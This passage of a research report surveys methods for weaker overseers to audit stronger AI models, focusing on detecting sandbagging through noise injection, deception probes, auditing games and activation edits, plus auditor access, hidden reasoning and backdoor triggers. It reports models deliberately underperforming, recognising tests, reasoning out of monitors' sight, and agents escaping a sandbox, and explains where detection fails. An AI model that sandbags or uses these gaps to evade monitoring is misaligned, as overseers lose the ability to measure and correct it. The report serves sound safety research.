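Agreement with published work was also a poor test. Claude could recite the published findings for one task, down to the individual components, without running any experiments. For another, it guessed something close to the published algorithm. Claude did not rely on memory alone, since its performance on the memorized task fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results. The published explanations were also sometimes unreliable. One component is said to attend to the previous word, but in a sample of 150 texts, it attended most to that word only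 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a check that needs no expert explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, as the agent claims, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this test, the agent's groupings were better than random ones on average but usually worse than the experts'. A weaker overseer could run such a check without understanding the task. But the check tests only whether the grouped heads are interchangeable, so the agent could still be wrong about what they do.

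These results come from an agent far more capable than its targets. A weaker agent would have to think of explanations for computations it could not perform itself. The AuditBench investigator often failed to think of explanations even when it had relevant evidence.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, Barez divides the work between an agent and an overseer who is an expert in the subject but knows nothing about neural networks. In the main example, a family doctor asks why a medical model advised against surgery. The agent turns the question into hypotheses, such as that the patient's age counted directly against surgery, or that it activated a more general representation of risk. To tell these apart, the agent tests the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. It then explains the result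 in medical terms, and the doctor decides whether the model's reasoning is sound.

The distinction matters because the doctor may ask for a correction. If the agent mistakes a representation of risk for one of age, removing it would stop the model from properly accounting for risk. The doctor can judge whether age should matter for this patient, but not whether the agent has correctly identified what the activations represent.

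Barez proposes that if an intervention at the suspected location fixes the problem, the agent had found the right location. The soft-prompt study is evidence against this rule, because its replacements often improved the answers without revealing why the model had failed. A doctor who saw only the improved answers could not tell whether the agent had found the cause. The agenda also calls for testing agents on artificial cases whose mechanism the experimenters already know. Those tests could measure how often an agent's hypotheses are right, but only for mechanisms that people know how to build.

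## Training and internal tests tried on the same sandbagging models

An overseer with no causal hypothesis can still disturb a model at random and see what happens to its score. Tice and colleagues used this idea to look for sandbagging, in work that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Their method, *noise injection*, changes the model's weights by random amounts:

new weight = old weight + σ × random number

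The random numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Ordinary models get worse as σ increases, but sandbagging models sometimes get better first.

The likely explanation is that a sandbagging model has both an ability and a mechanism that holds the ability back. Noise damages both, but the model's knowledge of science or maths comes from a very long training run and may survive noise that breaks the mechanism for hiding it. With a moderate amount of noise, the model then gives answers it had been withholding, but more noise damages the knowledge too and the score falls. The overseer doesn't need to know where the mechanism is or how it works.

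Tice and colleagues tried this on ordinary models and on models they had instructed or fine-tuned to underperform, measuring scores on multiple-choice tests. Noise could raise the sandbagging models' scores, which consistently distinguished them from the ordinary ones. Not every set of random numbers has this effect, but an auditor can repeat the trial with new ones. If each trial had a 60% chance of exposing a sandbagging model and the trials were independent, three trials would all fail about 6% of the time.

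A higher score isn't always a sign of hidden ability, though. On questions with four options, a model that deliberately gets everything wrong scores 0%, and noise that merely scrambled its answers would raise this to 25%. That rise would still be suspicious, because an honest model should do at least as well as guessing. But the noisy score has to be clearly above 25% to show that the model knows the subject.

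### A game that penalizes false alarms

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried noise and several other methods on one set of models. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team were specialists with access to the models' weights, so the game doesn't show what a weaker overseer could do.

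The red team built the models to be hard to detect. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Each had a password that switched the underperformance off, which gave the experimenters the ground truth, but the blue team didn't have the passwords. With the password, Cedar's score rose from 31% to 58% on the hacking challenges and from 75% to 90% on a set of reasoning problems. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose from 28% to 41%.

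The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. In AuditBench, the investigator knew that every target had a planted behaviour, so it could not raise a false alarm. Here the blue team could raise false alarms, and the rules penalized them. To win, the team had to assign an overall sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each benign model. A referee also had to find the evidence for each accusation reasonably clear.

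The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be benign, but not with the other four models. This restriction simulated an audit of a single unfamiliar model. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The team was not told its results between phases.

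| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, without training | Probability of sandbagging, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". The team's probabilities were extreme partly because the rules made it impossible to win with cautious ones.

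Even the one correct verdict in the first phase was partly right for the wrong reason. The blue team was more suspicious of Oak on the reasoning problems (92%), where it wasn't sandbagging, than on the hacking challenges (75%), where it was. The team's expectations misled it more clearly on Yew, a copy of the trusted reference model made to look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better and interpreted Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging.

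The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It tried many different instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in the score. But benign models improved as much as sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than the reference model. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, reading transcripts had been enough to catch one of two sandbagging models, with no false alarms. Reading Cedar's transcripts revealed nothing suspicious.

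### Reading the activations

The blue team also trained probes to detect deception. It told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, recorded its activations, and fitted a classifier to tell the two apart. It then applied the classifier to the model's activations during the tests.

The probes worked well on Cedar. Their deception scores were high on many of the tests, and more consistently high than for any other model. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when they supplied the password. This held even when they compared correct answers only with other correct answers, and wrong answers only with other wrong ones, so the probes weren't just detecting mistakes. The one puzzling exception was noughts and crosses, where the scores tended to be higher in games that Cedar played correctly.

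The team might have caught Cedar in the first phase if it had relied on this evidence. But it had reason to doubt the evidence, because harmless features of Baobab's and Oak's writing also produced high deception scores, and the team found no clean way to correct for them. Maple's scores looked high compared with those of a handful of ordinary conversations. After the game, the researchers used a larger and more varied set of conversations as the baseline, and the difference disappeared.

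Oak's probe failed, scoring no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team noticed the problem when it instructed Oak to underperform and the deception score didn't rise as the test score fell, so it disregarded the probe. This check is useful for any overseer because it creates a known case of sandbagging without requiring the password. But a probe that passes may still miss sandbagging that the model learned in training.

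The underlying difficulty is that a probe needs examples of honest behaviour for comparison, and the team could not be sure that an untrusted model was behaving honestly on any particular set of examples. Such a model is probably honest in ordinary chat, but chat differs from a difficult exam in many ways unrelated to deception. After the game, the researchers trained probes specifically to detect sandbagging, and these were about as useful as the deception probes. They gave Cedar higher scores on some tests and missed Oak.

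### Noise in the harder setting

The blue team didn't use noise injection. The researchers tried it only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so its results can't be compared with a blind verdict. They also used a variant that adds noise along a limited number of directions in the weights.

They scored it with a ratio from the earlier work:

improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

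If a model scores 30% without noise and its best noisy score is 45%, the ratio is 1.5. Taking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky runs, so even a benign model can have a ratio slightly above 1.

The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied so much within each group that one ratio is weak evidence of whether a particular model is sandbagging. On tests where the password raised Cedar's or Oak's score by at least ten percentage points, it multiplied the score by between 1.2 and 1.9, so in most cases noise recovered only a small part of the hidden ability. Noise also raised Cedar's score when the password had already unlocked the model, though often by a little less.

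The method had worked much better on models simply instructed to underperform, with ratios of around 2. An instruction in the prompt may be easier to disrupt than a behavior trained into the weights. Other evidence on trained models is mixed. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes noise as "surprisingly ineffective" in one test that combined it with fine-tuning, although it suggests that better algorithms might do much more.

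Taylor and colleagues think that, with great effort, noise might have come close to the results of training, but with false alarms. It would also have taken a lot of compute, because each ratio requires many complete runs of the test with different noise levels and random seeds, and a single hacking challenge can already take a model many steps.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team picked a problem that the model had struggled with, took a transcript of a more capable Claude model solving it, and fine-tuned the model on that one transcript many times. The team retested the model after each pass and kept the best result. The rules allowed up to 16 demonstrations per test, but the team used only one because it expected a single example to unlock a hidden ability without teaching a benign model much.

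This restored full performance in both sandbagging models on every test where they had been holding back. Cedar's gains were large, and larger on the tests where it had been sandbagging more. The blue team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

The team would probably have caught Oak as well, but it ran out of time to set up training on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. During the game, the team had trained Oak only on reasoning and coding problems. That training did not improve Oak's score on the hacking challenges, which made the team less suspicious and led it to the wrong verdict.

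Training on one task and testing on another worked for Cedar, which was sandbagging broadly. Training it on a single demonstration of a science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. But an overseer who doesn't know which tasks a model is sandbagging on can't rely on this method. Improvement on other tasks also doesn't prove sandbagging, since the benign reference model gained 10 points on reasoning problems after training on a coding problem.

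Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had revealed hidden abilities in some earlier studies. Here it improved none of the models and lowered most of their scores.

### Removing a fault and detecting it

The demonstrations also raised the scores of some benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning problems. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

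Benign models can improve because almost any model performs below its best on an unfamiliar test. It may misunderstand the format, call a tool incorrectly or give up too early. A demonstration corrects these problems along with any sandbagging, and the size of the gain doesn't show how much came from each. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password. The red team made Oak from a model that had scored 56% on the same challenges, while Oak scored 41% with the password, so some of the gain from training probably came from repairing ordinary damage.

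Training may also raise the scores of benign models, but this is harmless if the overseer only wants to remove sandbagging, because the score after training is a better estimate of what the model can do, whatever was wrong before. Detection is harder because the overseer must also avoid flagging benign models. Suppose that 10 models in 100 are sandbagging, and that training produces a large gain in all 10 and in a fifth of the 90 benign models. If the overseer flags every model with a large gain, it will flag 28 models, and only 10 of them, or 36%, will be sandbagging.

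Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the test before measuring dangerous abilities, even if they can't tell whether the models are sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, gives a reason to keep working on detection anyway. A model that hides one ability may be deceptive in other ways, and removing the sandbagging would not reveal this. The institute also notes that outside testers often aren't allowed to train the models they examine.

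For open-ended work such as research, there may be no good demonstrations to train on. A model that understood its situation might perform well wherever it suspected it was being trained, to avoid being changed, and keep sandbagging elsewhere. If developers used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, the model might underperform so consistently that there would be no good attempts to reward. The researchers didn't test any of these strategies.

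### How realistic the models were

The red team trained its two sandbagging models to underperform automatically. A real model might have to reason about when and how to sandbag, and an overseer could look for that reasoning in its chain of thought, so the game may have been too hard for the blue team. But it may also have been too easy, because a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might resist training that works on a simple password lock.

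Taylor and Bloom add in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that Cedar and Oak probably had no clear concept of themselves as sandbagging. This could explain why neither admitted to it, and perhaps why some of the internal tests did poorly. They suggest follow-up experiments on another model, which wasn't ready in time for the game but is more likely to represent itself as deliberately underperforming.

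The game was also small, with only ten models and one blue team across the trial and the final game. The results can reveal weaknesses in a method but can't give a detection rate. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and all the tests had answers a program could check.

### What the game compares

The blue team's improvement from one correct verdict to two in the second phase is weak evidence that training works better than internal tests. The team had another 80 hours with models it had already studied for 160, and its verdict on Oak went from right to wrong. Stronger evidence is that training on one demonstration fully restored both sandbagging models' performance on the tests concerned, whereas noise usually recovered much less.

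Neither method compared here is quite what a weaker overseer would use. The demonstrations were correct and came from a more capable model, so they were not weak labels. The probes, the main internal test during the game, read the models without changing them. Adding noise was an intervention, but the researchers tried it only when they already knew the answers.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues came closer to testing weak labels in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned several models of about seven billion parameters to perform poorly without a password, then tried to restore the hidden abilities with demonstrations from GPT-4, known correct answers, or answers from Llama-7B, an older model that performed worse than the locked models could with their passwords.

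One good demonstration was often enough on tasks that require long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a whole solution. Locked models trained on Llama-7B's answers did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password. They recovered only part of the performance gap, and adding more of these weak demonstrations didn't close it.

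Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the locked models exceeded their supervisor because its errors were hard to imitate, which is also one explanation for the original results with GPT-4. This partial success would be a problem in an audit. If training on weak labels raises a model's score from 20% to 30%, the increase shows that the model could do better than 20%, but not whether its true score is 30% or 60%.

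An overseer that can recognize good answers but not produce them can also use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the locked models on poor demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to reward their better attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability, as long as the demonstrations were not too poor. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) mentions a more recent method by Ryd and colleagues that also combines weak demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

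### An edit guided by a causal hypothesis

Tan and colleagues tested a much more precise intervention than adding noise. They hypothesized that the early layers of a sandbagging model represent an intention to underperform along one direction in the residual stream, and that a later layer uses this representation to determine the answer. If so, changing the representation at the right layer should restore the honest answer without training.

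Tan and colleagues tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters and four kinds of sandbagging, using multiple-choice science questions. To find the direction, they ran each model on 40 questions under both honest and sandbagging conditions, averaged the activations for each condition, and took the difference. They then edited the activations at one layer while the model was sandbagging, setting the signal along this direction to its average in the honest runs. They did this at every word position, whereas Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering used the same kind of edit only where the signal was too low.

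The hypothesis also predicts that the edit should fail if it comes too early, because later layers record the intention again, or too late, because the answer has already formed. In one Llama model, an edit at any single layer from 11 to 19 worked. In one Qwen model, the layers were still recording the intention after the answer had begun to form, so no single edit was enough. Editing one layer recovered 44% of the hidden ability, and editing five recovered 76%.

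For three of the four kinds of sandbagging, a single-layer edit recovered at least 70% of the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery across the runs was 96%. The layer where the model recorded the intention most strongly predicted the layer where the edit worked best (a correlation of 0.84). This correlation is better evidence for the hypothesis than the recovery alone, because the researchers could find where the intention was recorded most strongly without making any edits.

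The fourth kind of sandbagging changes the activations as a whole over many layers, and the single-layer edit failed in all 15 runs. Tan and colleagues restored these models by inserting the internal traces the password leaves when the model reads it. This has almost the same effect as typing the password into the prompt, so it wouldn't help an auditor who has no idea what the password looks like. However, traces of a wrong password in the same format worked just as well.

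These results are far better than those for noise, but they come from an easier test. The researchers needed runs in which they knew the model was being honest, which the blue team did not have. They also used questions with known answers to choose the best layer. They measured only how much ability the edit recovered in models they knew to be sandbagging and did not try it on benign models, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

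Tan and colleagues leave open whether someone could build the edit from correct answers alone, without an honest run to copy. They also acknowledge that anyone with enough access to edit a model's activations this way could usually fine-tune it instead.

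## What each approach needs

The table compares what the overseers in the seven cases needed. The sandbagging models have two rows because researchers tried both noise and training on them.

| Case | Access to the strong model | Labels or examples | Causal hypothesis | Answer checker | Overseer weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-level labels for GPT-4 | Permission to fine-tune | Weak labels | None | Ground truth | Yes |
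| AI agents inventing training methods | Fine-tuning, plus activations and weights for the best method | Weak labels | None | Ground truth on a server | The labelling model was, the agents were not |
| Hints (Woodpecker Distillation) | Editable reasoning, plus token probabilities and fine-tuning to train on the hints | None from the weak model | None | Program that compares final answers | Yes at maths, but about the same size |
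| Steering audit for gender and race | Activations | Sentences that contrast the concept's two ends | One direction carries the concept | None for three of four tasks, but a stated requirement | No |
| AuditBench investigator | Text for the best tools, activations for others | None | None in advance | The planted behaviour | No |
| Price check in Alpaca | Activations | Price problems with known answers | A complete algorithm | The algorithm's answer after each swap | No |
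| Sandbagging, noise | Weights | None | None | Test with known answers | No |
| Sandbagging, training | Permission to fine-tune | One correct demonstration from a stronger model | None | Test with known answers | No |

The overseer was weaker than the model it oversaw only in the cases that used weak labels or hints. When researchers changed activations or weights to diagnose a model, the overseer was a team of specialists or an AI model more capable than its target. The rows for the diagnostic cases therefore list what a capable overseer needed, and a weaker one might need more.

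### Fine-tuning, editable reasoning and internals

Weak-label supervision requires the least access. The overseer only needs to fine-tune the strong model, which a developer can allow without handing over the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers train the model through an online interface.

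Such a service may only allow plain fine-tuning, though. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that measures how far off a prediction was) as white-box access. The confidence loss is custom because its targets depend on the strong model's own predictions, which change during training. An overseer who isn't allowed to set a custom loss function could not use it.

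Testing a hint requires permission to edit the strong model's reasoning partway through. The same list includes viewing a model's raw chain of thought under black-box access, but doesn't mention editing it. Training on the hints requires more access, because Wang and colleagues train the model to match a whole set of token probabilities instead of a text.

Most of the other methods need activations or weights. The exception is AuditBench, where the best tools used only text. But they wrote the start of the target's reply or gave the target raw text outside any conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

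Noise injection changes the weights, but the auditor doesn't have to see them, because the developer could add the noise on its own servers and report the scores. The auditor would then have to trust those scores. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a similar problem with 1,500 small classifiers. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers could not detect this better than chance, however many queries it made. With access to the classifiers' internals, the auditor ranked a faked response as more suspicious than an honest one just under 70% of the time on average, up from 50%.

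### What outside auditors can get in 2026

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers decide what access outsiders get, they often allow only black-box access, and deeper access is "currently highly limited". *Expanding External Access* also describes black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought, as the usual arrangement. Outsiders also get little time; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

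Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The code doesn't specify what kind of access is appropriate. *Expanding External Access* suggests that black-box access corresponds to the code's "best practice", grey-box access to "the state of the art", and white-box access to "more innovative" processes. On that reading, a developer could follow best practice without letting outside evaluators fine-tune the model or read its activations.

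Outside researchers' access can be narrow even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. In its account of external testing, OpenAI also describes a review for confidentiality and accuracy before assessors publish detailed work.

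An outside auditor in 2026 can therefore usually test a model with many varied prompts and sometimes read its reasoning, but needs a special agreement for almost everything else in the table. This helps explain why so much research on activations uses small open models.

### Trade secrets and other objections

Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors white-box access, or something close to it. An auditor with this access can do everything a black-box auditor can, and can also study the model's internals or fine-tune it to look for dormant abilities. They also warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

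Developers worry about leaks. *Expanding External Access* describes several ways these could happen:

- Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design.
- An evaluator who fine-tunes a model may learn how to bypass its safeguards.
- Evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* states flatly that developers "will not grant such access" because of the risk to trade secrets.

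Another objection is that steering may not show how a model would behave in practice, because it can put the model into a state that no real input would produce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box test results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would really behave. The paper considers black-box access the necessary minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more.

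Casper and colleagues propose a partial solution to the leak problem, "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) built a service of this kind for open models, described in *NNsight and NDIF*. A researcher writes code for an intervention and sends it to a server that holds the model. The server returns only the requested results, so the researcher never needs the weights. In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3-8B an unfinished sentence about the city where the Louvre is located. The code replaces the activations for "Louvre" at one layer with those for "Colosseum", and the model answers "Rome".

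A commercial developer would need stricter limits, because some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. For unrestricted access, they suggest that auditors work on-site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

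The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns should not hold up safety-critical evaluations. It developed its recommendations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, sometimes without mentioning it in their reasoning. It cites steering tests on Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example of what this access allows. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but that doesn't invalidate its point about unspoken awareness.

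Requesting more queries is sometimes more useful than requesting more access. Goyal and colleagues also tested how accurately an auditor could estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, whereas more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the outputs. The steering audit instead tests whether a concept inside the model affects its decisions when the input doesn't state it.

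### Diagnosis needs labels too

The main weakness of weak labels is that the overseer has to supply answers. Interventional diagnosis doesn't require this, but most of the cases in the table still depend on correct answers at some other point.

Woodpecker Distillation needs correct final answers to sort its hints, and the weak model's answers would be a poor substitute because it gets 63% of the benchmark problems wrong. On those problems, sorting by the weak model's answers would label a hint harmful if it led to the right answer and helpful if it led to the weak model's wrong answer. The method discards a cut when all 16 hints get the same label, so the remaining training data would come from problems on which the strong model sometimes gives the weak model's answer, right or wrong. Training on this data would teach the strong model to agree with the weak model.

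Noise injection needs a test with known answers, because the sign of sandbagging is a rise in the score. The overseer doesn't need to be able to solve the test. For example, a program can check whether a model has completed a hacking challenge that the overseer could not. This is the most favourable situation for a weaker overseer, and automatic checking also helps with hints on maths problems. But many important tasks have no such program.

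The AuditBench investigator can work without knowing the planted behaviours, but the researchers needed to know them to measure how often it succeeded. They also used some of these behaviours to set the steering strength. For each test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for their activation oracle and kept the one that did better on validation prompts with known answers. An overseer examining an unfamiliar model would have to choose the steering strength and the question without known answers.

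In the Alpaca study, the algorithm supplies the labels by predicting what the model should answer after each swap. Only the steering audit largely avoids needing correct answers, but it requires a value judgment instead. In the procedure Cyberey and colleagues propose, the auditor first states whether the model's output should depend on a concept. For example, a university might require its admissions model to respond to applicants' educational background but not their gender. Experiments on the model can't establish that this requirement is right.

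White-box access can replace some labels. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four open language models, and scored them by the chance that a probe ranks a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. Probes trained on 100 labelled replies with the activations from one layer scored 92% on average, compared with 90% for probes trained on 3,000 labelled replies without activations.

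But this applied only to the kind of lie in the training data, where a model followed an instruction to deceive. With the most data and the deepest access, the probes scored 99% on average on that kind and 67% on new kinds, such as a model denying knowledge that it has. Adding more labelled examples of the original kind usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting the new ones. An overseer would need examples of the deception it is worried about, and it can't label a kind that nobody has recognized yet.

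### When nobody can check the answer

Suppose a strong model recommends an economic policy whose effects will take ten years to appear. There is no answer key, no program can check the recommendation, and the overseer can't judge it.

Weak-label training would still run, and might still improve the model, but the overseer could not measure the PGR or tell when the strong model had started to learn its supervisor's mistakes. A search like the one by Anthropic's agents would have no score to optimize.

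Hints would lose most of their value. If a few words changed the strong model's recommendation, that would suggest the model was not settled on it, but the overseer still couldn't tell which version was better. Taking the most common recommendation would reinforce any mistake the model makes consistently. Noise would also change the output, but the overseer couldn't tell whether it had recovered ability or damaged the model. The overseer would have to run the noise test on related tasks with known answers and hope that a model that sandbags on the original task would also sandbag on those. But a model may sandbag on only one kind of task, as Oak did with hacking challenges.

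An investigator could still question the model, but it could confirm only the faults it can recognize. Someone testing a causal hypothesis could no longer write an algorithm for the whole task but could test smaller predictions, such as that the name of the country's president should not affect the recommendation. The steering audit would be affected least, because it tests whether a concept changes the output, which doesn't require knowing whether the output is right.

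The remaining tests compare the model's outputs with each other. One of the agents' methods also did this, by checking whether the strong model still preferred the same reply after the order of the two replies was swapped. Such tests can reveal inconsistency or an unwanted influence, but a model that gives everyone the same bad advice would pass.

### Models that reason without writing it down

Hints also depend on the strong model writing out its reasoning, and models increasingly don't need to. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.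 The best of the models tested earlier managed problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

If a model can solve a problem in its activations and write only the answer, an overseer has nowhere to insert a hint. The overseer can ask the model to show its working, but the model may already have the answer by then, and the text may have little influence on that answer. Changing a line of the text would then reveal little about why the model was wrong. Models also seem likely to keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain design changes.

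Hints could remain useful on problems too long for a model to solve without writing down intermediate steps. Hidden reasoning is less of a problem for critiques of complete answers, because they don't have to interrupt the reasoning. Weak labels and interventions on activations don't need written reasoning, although longer hidden computations would probably be harder to describe in a causal hypothesis.

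### What it costs to check

Using a weak overseer saves less than one might expect, because most of the cost is in checking its suggestions. Wang and colleagues measured the average time for one training step of Woodpecker Distillation:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the weak model's hints | 8 | 0.6% |
| Training the strong model | 125 | 9.1% |
| Verifying the hints | 1,182 | 86.4% |
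| Writing the strong model's original solutions | About 53 | About 4% |

Verification takes so long because the strong model has to continue its solution after every hint. A hint has at most 32 tokens before trimming, while a continuation can have 8,192. Even if the hints took no time to generate, verification would be less than 1% shorter. With a larger strong model, it would take longer, however small the weak model was.

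The method would take far more work if people had to check the answers. It tries up to 48 hints on each of 3,756 problems, so it can produce about 180,000 final answers. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

An activation oracle takes more resources at the start but is reusable. Karvonen and colleagues trained one for a model with eight billion parameters in 10 hours of computing on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Training one for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours on the newer H200, so computing time grew roughly in line with model size. Once trained, the oracle also worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model without further training. These figures don't include the time someone spends checking whether its answers are true.

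Human time is harder to reduce. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had 48 person-hours per model and still ran out of time. A team of three with access to a single model would have about 120 person-hours in one working week, or about 480 in the 20 business days in the EU code. The blue team also didn't know which evidence to trust, and more time would not have solved that problem.

AI agents can take over some of this work, as they did in Anthropic's search for training methods and in AuditBench. In both cases a machine could score the results because the researchers already had the answers.

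## What each approach can certify

How hard it is to certify a model depends on the claim. To support "this model answers 95% of questions like these correctly", someone has to check a sample of answers. "This model has no hidden trigger" is much harder to support because it covers every possible input.

### Agreement is not accuracy

An overseer without the ground truth can still measure how often the strong model agrees with the weak labels. But agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a model that copies an 80%-accurate supervisor agrees with it 100% of the time and is itself 80% accurate. A model that is 95% accurate, with errors unrelated to the supervisor's, agrees with it only when both are right or both are wrong:

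agreement = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

An overseer who chose the model with the higher agreement would choose the worse one.

An agreement of 77% is also compatible with a wide range of accuracies. When the two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so

model's accuracy = supervisor's accuracy + share where only the model is right − share where only the supervisor is right

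Here the supervisor and the model disagree on 23% of the questions. At best, the model is right on all 20% that the supervisor got wrong and wrong on the other 3% where they disagree, so its accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.03 = 97%. At worst, the supervisor was right on all 23%, and the model's accuracy is 0.80 − 0.23 = 57%.

The formula also implies that, to find out whether the strong model is better than its supervisor, the overseer needs correct answers only for a random sample of the questions on which the two disagree. The supervisor can't provide these answers, because they are used to check its own.

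### What a clean sample shows

Suppose someone checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A checker who finds no failures in about 300 answers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, provided none of them fail. Showing that failures happen less than once in a million answers would therefore require about three million clean checks, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each.

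A weak checker also misses some failures. The bound rises to about 2% if the checker notices only half of them, and to about 20% if it notices one in twenty. An overseer can estimate the share of failures the checker notices by mixing known errors into the sample, but real errors may be harder to notice than the ones the overseer thought to plant.

The bound also applies only to the kind of input the checker sampled. If 5% of real use involves inputs unlike any in the sample, the model could fail on all of them, and the overall failure rate could be 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Unfamiliar data mattered in the image experiments with corrupted photographs, where most types of corruption left the strong model worse than its supervisor.

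### Two models with identical test results

The *separation theorem* in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) states that two models can get the same result on every test of their predictions and still behave very differently in use. A test of predictions is anything calculated from the test inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs. Examples include accuracy and calibration, which measures whether, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

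The proof constructs such a pair. Both models calculate a score from the features of an input, and the compromised model adds one term:

compromised score = reliable score + *W* × *v*

The feature *v* is zero in all the test data, so the extra term is zero too. Both models therefore give every test input the same score, and any test that flags one will flag the other. In use, *v* is sometimes 1, which shifts the compromised model's score by *W* and can reverse its answer.

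In a simulation with *W* = 8, both models were 82% accurate on the test data. Activating the extra feature left the reliable model at 82% but reduced the compromised one to 41%. A real counterpart of *v* could be a secret trigger phrase, or a sensor that gives a reading only in emergencies. The feature doesn't have to be exactly zero in the test data, because the models' test results remain close if it varies only slightly.

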